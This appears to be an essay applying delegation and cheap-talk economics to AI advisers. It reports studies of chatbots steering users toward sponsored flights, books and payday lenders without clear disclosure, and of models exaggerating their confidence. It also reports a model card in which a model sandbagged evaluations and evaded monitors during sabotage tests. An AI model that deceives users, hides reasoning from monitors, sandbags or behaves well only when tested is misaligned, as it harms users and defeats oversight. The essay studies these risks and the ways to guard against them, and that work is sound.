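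The truthful messages in the aligned states are not evidence that senders dislike lying, because telling the truth also paid best there. In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) tried to separate a dislike of lying from strategic thinking in an experiment with team decisions. They found that when the sender had something at stake, the vast majority of truthful messages were also the best response to the sender's beliefs about the other side.

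Trusting managers could have a larger effect than honest workers, because even a few of them change which message is best for workers to send. Suppose workers say "B" whenever A is not best for both, and managers then pick B. A worker who knows that C is best for both gets 10 points by saying "B". If he says "C" instead, he gets 100 from any manager who takes messages at face value. Once more than one manager in ten is like that, he gains on average by telling the truth, even if all the others ignore him. The message "C" then becomes informative, so more skeptical managers have to take it seriously too. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof call this strategic amplification.

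With a modest share of trusting managers and few honest workers, the theory predicts roughly what happened at q = 0.4, which would explain why advice survived there. It predicts that workers in the conflict state sometimes claim "B" and sometimes "C", and that managers who aren't trusting choose A after hearing "C" but sometimes A and sometimes B after hearing "B". The predicted percentages fit less well. If 23% of managers follow "C" because they are trusting, the model implies that about 36% should follow "B", but 61% did.

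There is little direct evidence of trusting managers. In the number game, 47% of managers believed every report, including a report of 6, which should have made them suspicious. But these managers were only slightly more likely than others to follow a worker's advice (a correlation of 0.11), and at the two higher values of q managers followed "C" too rarely. The 2016 version concluded that neither a dislike of lying nor credulity seemed to explain the informative messages. The 2026 version gives trusting managers a modest role, mainly because a model that includes them produces a similar overall pattern.

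Limited reasoning also explains part of the pattern. If level-0 workers are honest and level-0 managers believe them, then workers one step up lie only in the conflict state, by saying "C". Managers who foresee this respond to "C" with A. A worker who thought one step further would then stop saying "C" even when C was best for both, but workers in that situation still said it more than 90% of the time. Either very few of them thought that far ahead, or they expected some managers to believe them, which is again the explanation based on trust.

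All of these results come from students who exchanged fixed messages with strangers. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that people typically lie more with fixed messages than in free conversation. A worker who advises the same manager for years also has a reputation to lose, so he would probably be more candid about conflicts than these workers were.

### A taste for control

People may also keep control because they like to decide for themselves. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite two studies that try to measure this preference, *The intrinsic value of decision rights* by Bartling, Fehr and Herz and *The control premium* by Owens, Grossman and Fackler. Both separate the value people put on making a decision from what the decision earns them, and give a reason to expect that people will be reluctant to delegate even when delegating would earn them more.

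A preference for keeping the decision would not have to be very strong to matter. In the uniform-quadratic model, full delegation lowers the principal's loss by at most 1/48 compared with taking advice, whatever the bias. That is a quarter of her loss when she decides without any information from the agent. A principal willing to accept that much extra loss to make the decision herself would never delegate fully.

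The Amsterdam managers show little sign of a taste for control. Their answers to questions about control, power and authority did not predict whether they delegated. Those who had earned more with delegation than with advice in the earlier rounds were more likely to delegate later, with a correlation of 0.60 at q = 0.75 and 0.34 at q = 0.4. A taste for control is most plausible at q = 0.75, where the two arrangements had earned managers almost the same and 63% still kept the decision. But the stakes were too small to show how strong such a taste might be, because at 250 points to the euro, the average difference between the two arrangements was worth less than one cent per decision.

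## Do these results carry over to AI advisers?

An AI assistant on a travel site that earns commissions is in much the same position as the adviser who sells the fund. Its user wants a cheap and convenient flight, while the company behind it earns more from some airlines than from others. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. An AI can also have a bias that nobody intended, if training has given it an objective somewhat different from its user's.

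The earlier results mostly assume that the adviser has a stable objective, knows its own bias and foresees how the operator will use its advice, and that the operator knows how large the bias is. None of these assumptions clearly holds for current language models, although a company that tunes a model can meet some of them in the model's place.

### Is the objective stable?

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models instructions that put the company's interest in conflict with the user's. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials per model and test. In the flight tests, they told the model that three airlines sponsored the site and had it choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and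 a comparable one at $500 to $700. In the last two tests below, they told the model to promote its sponsors.

| What the model did | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the sponsored flight | 47% | 61% | 45% |
| Brought up the sponsored flight after the user asked to book the other one | 42% | 11% | 79% |
| Did not clearly disclose the sponsorship when it did so | 72% | 55% | 71% |
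| Promoted a study tool to a user with a math problem that the model could solve itself | 68% | 58% | 4% |
| Promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress | 96% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o's bias varied by product. It almost never advertised the study tools but promoted the payday lenders every time. Its bias also seems to have changed between the two studies. Wu and colleagues' results imply that it recommended the sponsored flight about 71% of the time, compared with 45% in Maier and colleagues' study. Maier and colleagues think the most likely reason is that OpenAI had updated the model while keeping the same name.

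In the flight test, sponsored recommendations also fell from 47% to 1% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, a request of about thirty tokens. The models seem to have been following instructions more than pursuing sales, since a human adviser on commission would still have a reason to steer the client after drawing up a table.

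The exact percentages call for some caution because Maier and colleagues describe three errors in their first attempt, each of which changed a result by tens of percentage points. In one, the model that graded the answers counted a sponsorship as disclosed because the word "sponsor" appeared in the adviser's hidden reasoning.

The company is more plausibly an agent with a stable objective than the model is. It knows its commissions, writes the instructions and can measure which wording leads to more bookings. *TourMart* (2026), a study of AI travel agents, describes such conversion tests as platforms' main measurement tool. The theory can therefore apply to a chatbot with no aims of its own if we treat the company as the agent and the chatbot as its way of sending messages.

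### Does the AI know its bias and foresee how its advice will be used?

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as the adviser in the uniform-quadratic game. Each prompt gave the model the state, its bias (from 0 to 0.12) and the payoff rule, and the model sent one message.

In theory, an adviser with a bias of 0.12 can credibly communicate only whether the state is above or below 0.26. The models instead reported the state plus the bias, so if the state was 0.5, they would report 0.62. A receiver who knows this pattern can subtract 0.12 to recover the state. The results imply that a receiver who did so would typically lose about 0.002, compared with 0.035 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium and 0.014 under full delegation. Even a receiver who took the reported number at face value would lose only about 0.014.

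The reasoning models were fairly good at identifying the conflict. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked models which action each side would prefer, the reasoning models got both answers right 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. But the prompt stated the bias. The experiment does not test whether a model can recognize a bias it acquired in training, which is harder.

The evidence that the models anticipate how the receiver will respond is weaker. A level-1 player assumes the receiver believes every number, so its best strategy is to add exactly its bias of 0.12. An adviser who expected the receiver to subtract 0.12 would add 0.24 instead. The models behaved like level-1 players, and they revealed almost the same amount whether the prompt told them to maximize their payoff or to be honest.

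Some of the models could produce the equilibrium strategy when the prompt stated how many ranges there should be. The four reasoning models then named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, and the others almost never did. The reasoning models may have recalled a well-known formula without working out the strategy. When the prompt gave an impossible number of ranges, only Gemini 3.5 Flash still named correct ranges with any regularity, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

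The game also gave the models no reason to be vague. Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted the receiver to each model's messages afterwards, so the receiver would have corrected for any constant exaggeration, and vague messages would only have increased the sender's loss. They acknowledge that their results do not show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender.

A model might learn to be vague without foreseeing how people will respond. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which programs trained by trial and error in Crawford and Sobel's game tended to reveal less as the bias grew. A chatbot trained to increase bookings could learn to reveal less in the same way, because training would reinforce whatever wording led customers to book.

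### Steering the decision or only wanting a different one

Whether an operator should keep control depends on whether the AI's bias affects its advice or only the decisions it would make if it were in charge. The losses below are for a bias of 0.1.

| How the AI behaves | Loss with retained control | Loss with full delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Shades its advice and adapts to how the operator reads it | 0.031 | 0.010 |
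| Always adds the same amount, which the operator knows and subtracts | 0 | 0.010 |
| Reports truthfully but would act on its own objective | 0 | 0.010 |

In the first case, the cheap-talk results apply and Dessein's ranking holds, so the operator does better by letting the AI decide. In the other two, she should keep the decision however small the bias is, as long as she has time to make it. Keeping it helps her even more if she knows facts that the AI does not.

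To tell the first case from the second, the operator has to find out whether the AI exaggerates more once she starts to discount what it says. She can ask it questions whose answers she already knows, both before and after she starts discounting. The test is informative only if the AI behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

The models in the Crawford–Sobel game fit the second case. The comparison-table result suggests something close to the third case, since the models nearly stopped steering once they had to set out the facts. But an adviser can also steer by choosing which true facts to emphasize.

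### How people respond to a conflicted AI

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US chose a book from a real catalog. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page and others talked to one of five frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

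| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot listed them first and described them neutrally | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade without being noticed | 41% | 10% |

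The detection score is the percentage of books named by a participant as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias score zero.

Everyone in this experiment made the final decision themselves, and most of those facing an openly persuasive chatbot still chose what it promoted. The warning and labels told people about the conflict of interest, so in theory they should have discounted the advice, but the drop in the share choosing what the chatbot promoted, from 61% to 56%, is not statistically significant. These participants behaved more like Ottaviani's naive investors than like the principal in Crawford and Sobel's model.

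The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but their caveats about the other books and their flat descriptions of them predicted people's choices better than the praise did. Outright fabrication was rare, so an operator who only checked an adviser's statements for accuracy would miss most of this steering. The third case in the earlier table therefore requires the AI to tell the operator about the alternatives as fully as she would want, as well as to avoid false statements.

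How much the steering harmed people is unclear. After choosing, they could swap the book for a dollar, and those a chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others did. Sponsorship was random, so the promoted books were no worse on average, and at most people got a book that suited their tastes less well. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns against treating product choice as a measure of the buyer's welfare. An adviser earning commission on overpriced flights or loans would probably do more harm.

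Advertising may also leave the AI with less information. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that users worried about privacy may withhold context that an assistant needs, and cites a survey in which some respondents said advertising would make them less willing to use personalization. This is like the investor not telling the adviser about the house, which makes delegating worse for the investor.

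### Does the operator know how large the bias is?

A client can ask a human adviser what commission he earns. But according to *TourMart*, no public measure exists of how much commissions influence any deployed travel assistant. Conversion tests don't measure this, because their data look the same whether a message sells the traveler a worse match or finds a better flight.

People's own guesses about an AI can be far off. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, combine an experiment with a model of delegation. In the model, a user can delegate a problem to the AI, study it at a cost c and then decide, or act without studying it. The AI chooses what would suit the average person, plus a bias b that may differ from problem to problem. The user's own tastes differ from the average by θ. If the biases average zero over all problems, a user who understands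 the AI should delegate when

average of b² + θ² < the smaller of V and c + R

where V is the loss from acting without studying the problem and R is the loss that remains after studying it. The user loses θ² because the AI does not know how her tastes differ from other people's.

Users may underestimate both losses. If they expect only a fraction r of the AI's bias, and assume that it shares a fraction ρ of their personal difference from the average, the left side becomes

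r² × average of b² + (1 − ρ)² × θ²

so they delegate too readily.

To estimate r and ρ, He and colleagues recruited 300 people in the US in January 2025. Participants first made nine choices about risk, patience, generosity and strategy, with small sums at stake. They then predicted the average choice GPT-4o had made on behalf of a human user in the same problems and one new one. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. Here are six of the problems.

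| Problem | People's average choice | People's average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens wagered out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the wager | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens wagered out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the wager | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens in 60 days that are worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
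| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. The estimates of r range from 0.08 to 0.20, and those of ρ from 0.15 to 0.49. A positive ρ means, for example, that people who gave away more themselves also expected GPT-4o to give away more. A user with r = 0.15 and ρ = 0.4 would take into account only about 2% of the true loss from the AI's bias and 36% of the loss from her own unusual tastes.

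Because of this misperception, a better-aligned AI can leave its user worse off. Suppose r is 0.5, the user has average tastes, and she loses 1 if she acts without studying the problem. If an AI has a bias of 2.1 in every problem, she perceives it as 1.05. She expects to lose slightly more than 1 by delegating, so she keeps the decision. If developers reduce the bias to 1.9, she expects to lose only 0.90 by delegating. She then delegates whenever the effort of studying the problem would be a loss of more than 0.90, and she actually loses 3.61.

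The participants did not delegate anything, so the conclusion that people delegate too much comes from the theoretical model. GPT-4o had to answer immediately, without reasoning or knowing anything about the user. According to He and colleagues, newer models may come closer to what people expect, but people will probably keep projecting their own tastes onto AI. Frequent AI users did not make more accurate predictions than other participants. In a second experiment, people projected their tastes onto other humans to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

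### Which loss formula fits which kind of bias?

A commission that favors the same airlines in every conversation gives an AI a systematic bias b. If the AI decides, the operator's loss is b². If it advises and steers, the loss is about b/3 for small biases, as with a human adviser.

GPT-4o's wagers are closer to the case where the bias varies by task and averages roughly zero. As a share of the tokens available, it wagered 20 percentage points less than people did in the first problem and 16 points more in the second, so its average bias was only about −2 points. If every person had the average tastes, a steady bias of that size would cause them a loss of 0.0005 per decision. Because the bias b varies between the problems, the loss is instead the average of b², which is 0.033, more than sixty times as much.

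An operator who can measure the bias for each type of task does not have to accept that average, because she can delegate the tasks in which the bias is small and keep the others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating particular types of problem can be rational even when the AI is moderately misaligned. If the AI knows the direction of its bias in a given task and she does not, it is like the adviser whose bias may be up or down by the same amount. When the bias is large, asking for the AI's advice can then be better than letting it decide, even if it slants that advice to influence her decision.

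An AI that does not know its own bias may be unsure what it will turn out to want and allow for that when it acts. In that case, the operator's loss from delegating is the square of the effective bias.

Alternatively, training may have given the AI a mistaken idea of what the operator wants, so that it believes x + b is best for her. This seems the more likely kind of bias in a trained model. If the operator doesn't know b, she loses the average of b² over its possible values, whether she delegates or follows the AI's recommendation. Keeping control helps her if she can get the AI to report the facts separately from its view of what is best.

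### Can anyone check what the AI is trying to do?

One way to look for hidden objectives is to read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes while working on a problem. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described this as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The model card, as quoted in The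 Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior. OpenAI stresses that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade, and that it found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text.

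These two findings have opposite effects on the operator's loss. When the AI's bias is uncertain, her expected loss from delegating is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the bias. Suppose better training cuts her estimate of the average bias from 0.1 to 0.05, while poorer monitoring raises the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.12. Her expected loss rises from 0.0125 to 0.0169, even though the AI is probably better aligned. The findings may also not be independent. If the flags relied partly on reading the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning would receive fewer flags.

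Monitoring may become even harder. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers alarmed several safety experts, who feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

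An operator may not know whether an AI adviser shares her goals. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies delegation to an AI that is either completely aligned or completely misaligned.

### When does the operator's final say become a formality?

Suppose an operator receives 100 recommendations a day from an AI with a bias of 0.1 and has time to check ten of them properly. Checking lets her find the right action, so she loses nothing on those ten. For each of the other 90, approving the recommendation gives a loss of 0.01 and falling back on the default of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.083, so she should approve them all. Her average loss is then 0.009, compared with 0.010 if she had delegated all 100 decisions to the AI.

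Her final say makes no difference when she cannot check a recommendation and would rather approve it than use the default. In this example, she would approve every unchecked recommendation as long as the bias is below 0.289. As with Aghion and Tirole's manager, the AI then has real authority, although she has kept the formal right to decide. That right still protects her against a larger bias, but only if she knows the bias is larger. Ten random checks a day could also deter an AI from exaggerating, if it cared about being caught and could not tell which recommendations she would check.

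*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) shows that requiring a human to review an algorithm's predictions can make decisions worse. In the model, an organization sees the prediction and then either acts on it or passes the case to a human who has some private information but somewhat different preferences. Passing the case on helps only if the human's information could lead to either decision and the organization would agree with the human's choice each way.

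For example, suppose a bank wants to approve any loan with more than a 50% chance of repayment, while its more cautious loan officer requires 60%. The algorithm gives one applicant an 80% chance. If the officer only glances at the file, his review might move the estimate to 84% or 65%. He approves the loan either way, so his review changes nothing. A careful reading might move the estimate to 95% or 40%, and he would then reject the loans at 40%, which the bank would not want either. But if a less careful reading moves it to 90% or 55%, he will reject loans at 55% that the bank would have approved, and the bank would do better without his review.

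## How should an operator decide when an AI's objective cannot be verified?

An operator who knows an AI's bias can set a cap, and one who knows the odds of each possible bias can calculate an average loss. Often she knows less. She may believe that the AI is probably honest but have no idea what it would do if it were not. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) finds the best rule for this case. The adviser tells the truth with a known probability, α, and otherwise may say anything. The operator chooses the rule that minimizes her expected loss, assuming that a dishonest adviser does as much damage as it can.

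### A range of advice to trust

Suppose an AI advises the investor and knows the right share exactly. She has to choose a rule for how she will respond to each figure it might name. A dishonest AI that knows her rule will name whichever figure leads her furthest from the right share. With squared losses, she always ends up at the lowest or highest share her rule allows.

The operator's best rule is to set a lower and an upper limit, follow the AI when it recommends a share between them, and use the nearer limit otherwise. Following recommendations between the limits is safe because it gives a dishonest AI no extra way to hurt her. Dworczak and Smolin call the shares she follows the trust region. They prove that the best rule always has this form, although the region can have a complicated shape when there are more than two possible states.

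If all shares are equally likely to be right, the limits are equally far from 50%, so she only needs to find the upper one, h. Raising it slightly helps when the AI is honest and the right share is above h, and the total gain is proportional to (1 − h)². It hurts when the AI is dishonest and the right share is below 50%, because the AI then names a high figure. That cost is proportional to h − 1/4. The best limit balances the two:

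α(1 − h)² = (1 − α)(h − 1/4)

With an 80% chance that the AI is honest, h is about 0.67. She invests 60% if the AI recommends 60%, but only 67% if it recommends 90%.

| Chance that the AI is honest | Figures she follows | Worst-case loss with this rule | Worst-case loss if she follows every figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None (she invests 50%) | 0.083 | 0.292 |
| 60% | 45% to 55% | 0.081 | 0.233 |
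| 80% | 33% to 67% | 0.059 | 0.117 |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | 0.0050 | 0.0058 |

If the AI has an 80% chance of being honest, following every figure it gives is worse in the worst case than ignoring it. Following every figure becomes better only when that chance is above 6/7, or about 86%.

Unlike a cap on a biased agent, this rule doesn't require the operator to bind herself. An honest AI recommends more than 67% when the right share averages 84%, and the most damaging AI does so when it averages 25%. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is 67%, so she has no reason to change her choice. (The dishonest AI has to spread its lies so that this holds for every high figure separately, and Dworczak and Smolin show that it can.)

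Their own adviser reports the probability that a statement is true, and the algebra is the same when losses are squared. They suggest using the rule in radiology. If a model reports a moderate probability of cancer, the doctor uses it as it stands. If the model is almost certain either way, she treats its report as strong evidence but asks for another test or a second reading before acting. If missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm, the range of reports she uses as they stand shifts towards higher probabilities, because she already acts cautiously there and a false report changes her decision less.

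If the operator also has evidence of her own, she combines it with the trusted report in the usual way, but she should not share it with the AI beforehand.

### How likely must honesty be?

The AI is useless to the investor when the chance that it is honest is 50% or less. The same threshold applies whenever there are only two possible states. With more states, the AI can be useful even if that chance is much lower.

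For example, suppose a prize is in one of ten boxes and the AI knows which. If the AI is honest with probability 0.3, an operator who opens the box it names wins at least 30% of the time, compared with 10% if she guesses. To make the advice useless, a dishonest AI would have to choose its messages so that every box is equally likely to hold the prize after any message. It can do this only if the chance of honesty is 10% or less. Dworczak and Smolin show that with N states this threshold is always between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the adviser knows, as long as the operator can respond to every small piece of information.

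A yes-or-no decision may require more. Suppose a project's value is equally likely to be anything from −2 to 1, so an operator without advice rejects it. An honest AI recommends only the good projects, which is worth 1/6 on average. The most damaging AI recommends only the bad ones, which costs her 2/3. Following the advice is worthwhile if

α/6 > (1 − α) × 2/3

or when α is above 0.8. She should follow the AI completely above that level and ignore it below, since she cannot partly approve a project.

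These thresholds assume the worst about an AI that is not honest. Many faulty systems are merely biased or careless, so an AI below the threshold may still be useful, but the operator can't be sure without knowing more about how the AI fails.

### Delegating every problem or only some

*Robust Trust* treats one decision at a time. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* also examines when an operator should be willing to hand over any decision that might come up, and concludes that she almost never should, unless the AI shares her values very closely.

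Suppose that in some situation the operator would choose A even after learning the AI's exact beliefs and values, while the AI would choose B. She would then want to keep any decision in which A and B are the only options and the choice matters only in that situation. She would therefore delegate every decision only if, knowing the AI's beliefs and values, she agreed with its ranking of any two options. The adviser with a bias of 0.1 fails this test, even though the investor loses only 0.01 by letting him choose a share. If the only options were the right share and one 10 points higher, he would always choose the higher one.

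Delegating one kind of decision requires much less agreement. Suppose a forecaster always says 60% when it is certain to rain and 40% when it is certain not to. The operator, who thinks the chance of rain is 50%, is offered a bet that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. On average, she would gain nothing by taking it. If the forecaster decides for her, he takes the bet only when it will rain, so she gains 25 cents on average. If the bet cost 90 cents, he would refuse it even when rain was certain, because he would put the chance at only 60%. She would disagree if she knew what his forecasts meant, but she would have refused the bet without his help too, so she loses nothing by delegating.

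### Accuracy against values

The paper weighs an agent's accuracy against its values with another set of boxes. Each box contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability. Whoever decides can open the box, which gives the operator that amount, or leave it closed, which gives her nothing. If the operator decides, she should always open the box, which gives her 2 on average.

The agent knows more because it first sees one of the two amounts that are not in the box. An unbiased agent would leave the box closed if it saw the 8, since the remaining amounts average −1, and would open it otherwise. The average payoff would be 7/3, so the agent's information is worth 1/3.

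However, the agent in the example is biased. It is equally likely to value opening the box at 4 more than the operator does or at 3 less.

| Agent's bias | When it opens the box | Operator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unless it saw the 8 | 2.33 |
| +4 | Always | 2.00 |
| −3 | Only if it saw the −5 | 1.83 |
| +4 or −3, with equal odds | Depends on the bias | 1.92 |

The operator should therefore decide for herself, but the advantage is only 1/12. The paper reports a much larger advantage because it gives the agent's gains as 32/12, although the outcomes in its table add up to 43/12.

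A smaller bias would do no harm, because any upward bias below 1 or downward bias below 1.5 leaves the agent's decisions the same as they would be without a bias. Delegating then gains the operator 1/3, so the agent is worth trusting with this particular kind of decision even though it is imperfectly aligned.

In a second example, the paper recommends delegating to an agent that charges a $50 fee, but a direct calculation shows that the operator does better deciding alone. The box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, so without the agent, she would leave it closed. The agent again sees one amount that is not in the box, and it values each amount at the square root of its size, with a minus sign for losses. Its decisions are worth about $23 to her before the fee. She would lose about $27 on average if she always paid the fee, or about $2 if she paid only when the agent opened the box. Although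 the paper describes the agent as cautious, the square root shrinks large losses as well as large gains, so the agent sometimes opens a box that the operator would leave closed if she had the same information.

### What the AI is able to do

An agent may also have options that the operator lacks, which the paper calls its reach. Suppose the operator faces one of three boxes at random, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. If she opens only boxes with an average of at least zero, she gets 0.67 per decision. An agent with the same beliefs and values faces one of five boxes at random, the same three plus two with averages of 2.5 and 5, and gets 1.9. She would therefore gain from delegating even if the agent charged her a fee, as long as it was less than 1.23 per decision.

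Greater reach can also make delegation much worse, since an AI may have harmful options that the operator would not have. Comparing the AI's decisions with the operator's on the same problems would miss both this harm and the benefits of greater reach.

In *Friend or Foe*, an operator limits the harm from a possibly hostile AI by choosing what information it can use. For example, a hospital knows that a quarter of its patients need a risky treatment. It gives the AI one attribute, which 1% of patients have, and asks how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. The AI can get at most 1% of patients treated wrongly, by falsely claiming that everyone with the attribute needs the treatment. It can't get the other 99% treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need it, which the hospital knows is false.

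In exchange for this safety, the hospital gets little help from a well-meaning AI. The protection is also weaker when about half of all patients need treatment, because the AI could then plausibly recommend treating either the 1% or the 99%.

### What each approach requires the operator to know

To set a cap, the operator needs to know the direction and approximate size of the AI's bias. Small mistakes about the size usually add little to her loss. If she sets the cap at 90% for a bias of 0.1 and the bias is really 0.3, her loss is 0.063, compared with 0.054 for the best cap. Her mistake is much more serious if the AI is hostile. The next table compares this cap with the range she should trust when the chance of honesty is 80%.

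| What the AI is really like | Loss with a cap at 90% | Loss with a range of 33% to 67% |
|---|---|---|
| Always has a bias of 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| Has a bias of 0.1 with probability 0.8, otherwise hostile | 0.110 | 0.061 |
| Always hostile | 0.516 | 0.201 |

If the AI is only slightly biased, she loses about three times as much with the trusted range as with the cap. If there is a one-in-five chance that the AI is hostile, she loses more with the cap than the 0.083 she would lose by deciding blind, but she still loses less than that with the range.

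The trusted range depends on the operator's estimate of the chance that the AI is honest, and there is no established way to measure this. If she estimates 80%, the range is safe as long as the true chance is above about 66%. Below that, it can leave her worse off than ignoring the AI. The chance also applies to the AI as a whole, not separately to each decision, so using the same AI more often does not spread the risk. If she uses it for a thousand decisions, she will probably lose about 0.023 on each, but there is a 20% chance that she could lose 0.201 on each.

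The approach in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* requires the most knowledge. The operator needs probabilities for the AI's accuracy and values, and for the problems that she and the AI would each face. With these, she can compare delegation with deciding alone even when the AI is neither honest nor hostile. But small errors in her estimates can change the answer. In the first box example, if the downward bias is 1 instead of 3, delegating is worth 2.17 and becomes the better choice.

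An operator who has good evidence about an AI's bias in a particular task should probably use a cap. If she cannot rule out that the AI is hostile, the trusted range is safer, though it gives her worse results than a cap whenever the AI is merely biased.

### Learning from repeated delegation

The operator could instead try delegating and see how well it goes. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* treats this as a bandit problem, in which a player learns which of several slot machines pays best by playing them. In preliminary simulations, a standard algorithm usually chose the option with the better record and sometimes tried the other in case its record was misleading. It settled on the right option as long as the payoffs did not vary too much.

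Learning from average results whether delegating is worse can take a long time. In the first box example, delegating is worse by only 1/12 on average, while the payoffs range from −5 to 8. To detect the difference reliably, the operator would need to compare about 27,000 delegated decisions with as many of their own. This delay matters little when the average loss from delegating is so small.

Learning is much less useful when a single error can do great harm. Suppose each successful delegation gains the operator 1 and each failure loses her 1,000, so delegation is worthwhile only if it fails less than about once in 1,000 times. After 300 successes in a row, she can reasonably rule out failure rates above 1%, but that is still ten times too high. She would need about 3,000 successes in a row to rule out a rate of 0.1%, and if that were the true rate, she should expect about three failures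 in 3,000 delegations. The paper recommends calculating in advance for decisions with such high stakes.

A clean record also means little if the AI behaves well only while someone is assessing it. Suppose the operator starts with an 80% estimate of honesty, and a dishonest AI would reveal its dishonesty in one trial out of 20. After 60 clean trials, her estimate should be about 99%. But if a dishonest AI can recognize the trials and behave perfectly in them, her estimate should stay at 80% however many trials she runs. If she raises it to 99%, she will trust figures from 8% to 92%, and her worst-case loss will be 0.094, more than if she ignored the AI.

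*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) makes the same point about tests in simulated environments. According to *Friend or Foe*, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose giving an AI tasks without revealing which are tests, and preventing it from remembering earlier ones. With enough tests, a misaligned AI either eventually slips up or behaves well throughout to avoid being caught, and the operator gets her best possible outcome. This works only if the tests are convincing, which is harder to achieve with the models that can evade monitoring.

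### When the AI reports its own confidence

Operators often rely on an AI to tell them which tasks it can handle. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI that earns a fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. The user doesn't know how capable or honest the AI is, and she sees its performance only on the tasks she delegates.

Suppose a task is worth 10 to the operator. She can do it herself at a cost of 4 or pay the AI 1 to try, so she should delegate if the AI's chance of success is above 70%. Half of the tasks are easy for the AI, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. An honest AI claims confidence only on the easy ones, while a dishonest one always claims it. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is honest, the chance of success after a confident report is 73%, so she delegates.

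If the AI then fails, her estimate of the chance that it is honest falls to 16%. The next time it reports confidence, she puts its chance of success at only 63%, so she does the task herself and learns nothing more about the AI. An honest AI fails on a tenth of the tasks it is confident about, so she may give up on an honest one after a single failure.

A dishonest AI can also gain by admitting doubt early on. If the user believes that only an honest AI would do this, she will trust its next confident report, even though by then it may have no reason to be truthful. But complete honesty is not an equilibrium in either period of Arghal and colleagues' two-period game. If the user expected complete honesty, she would blame every failure on bad luck, and the AI could exaggerate without harming its reputation.

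They also put a language model in the AI's role and told it the true chance that it would succeed at each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. By their calculation, its reports eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation. Even a user who understood exactly how the model exaggerated could not recover most of this loss, because the model gave the same report for both easy and hard tasks. If it had exaggerated by a constant amount, the user could easily have subtracted that amount.

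### The cost of checking

Checking the AI's work would solve many of these problems if it took no time or effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it without checking the result, or delegate it and check for errors. If she finds an error, she redoes the task.

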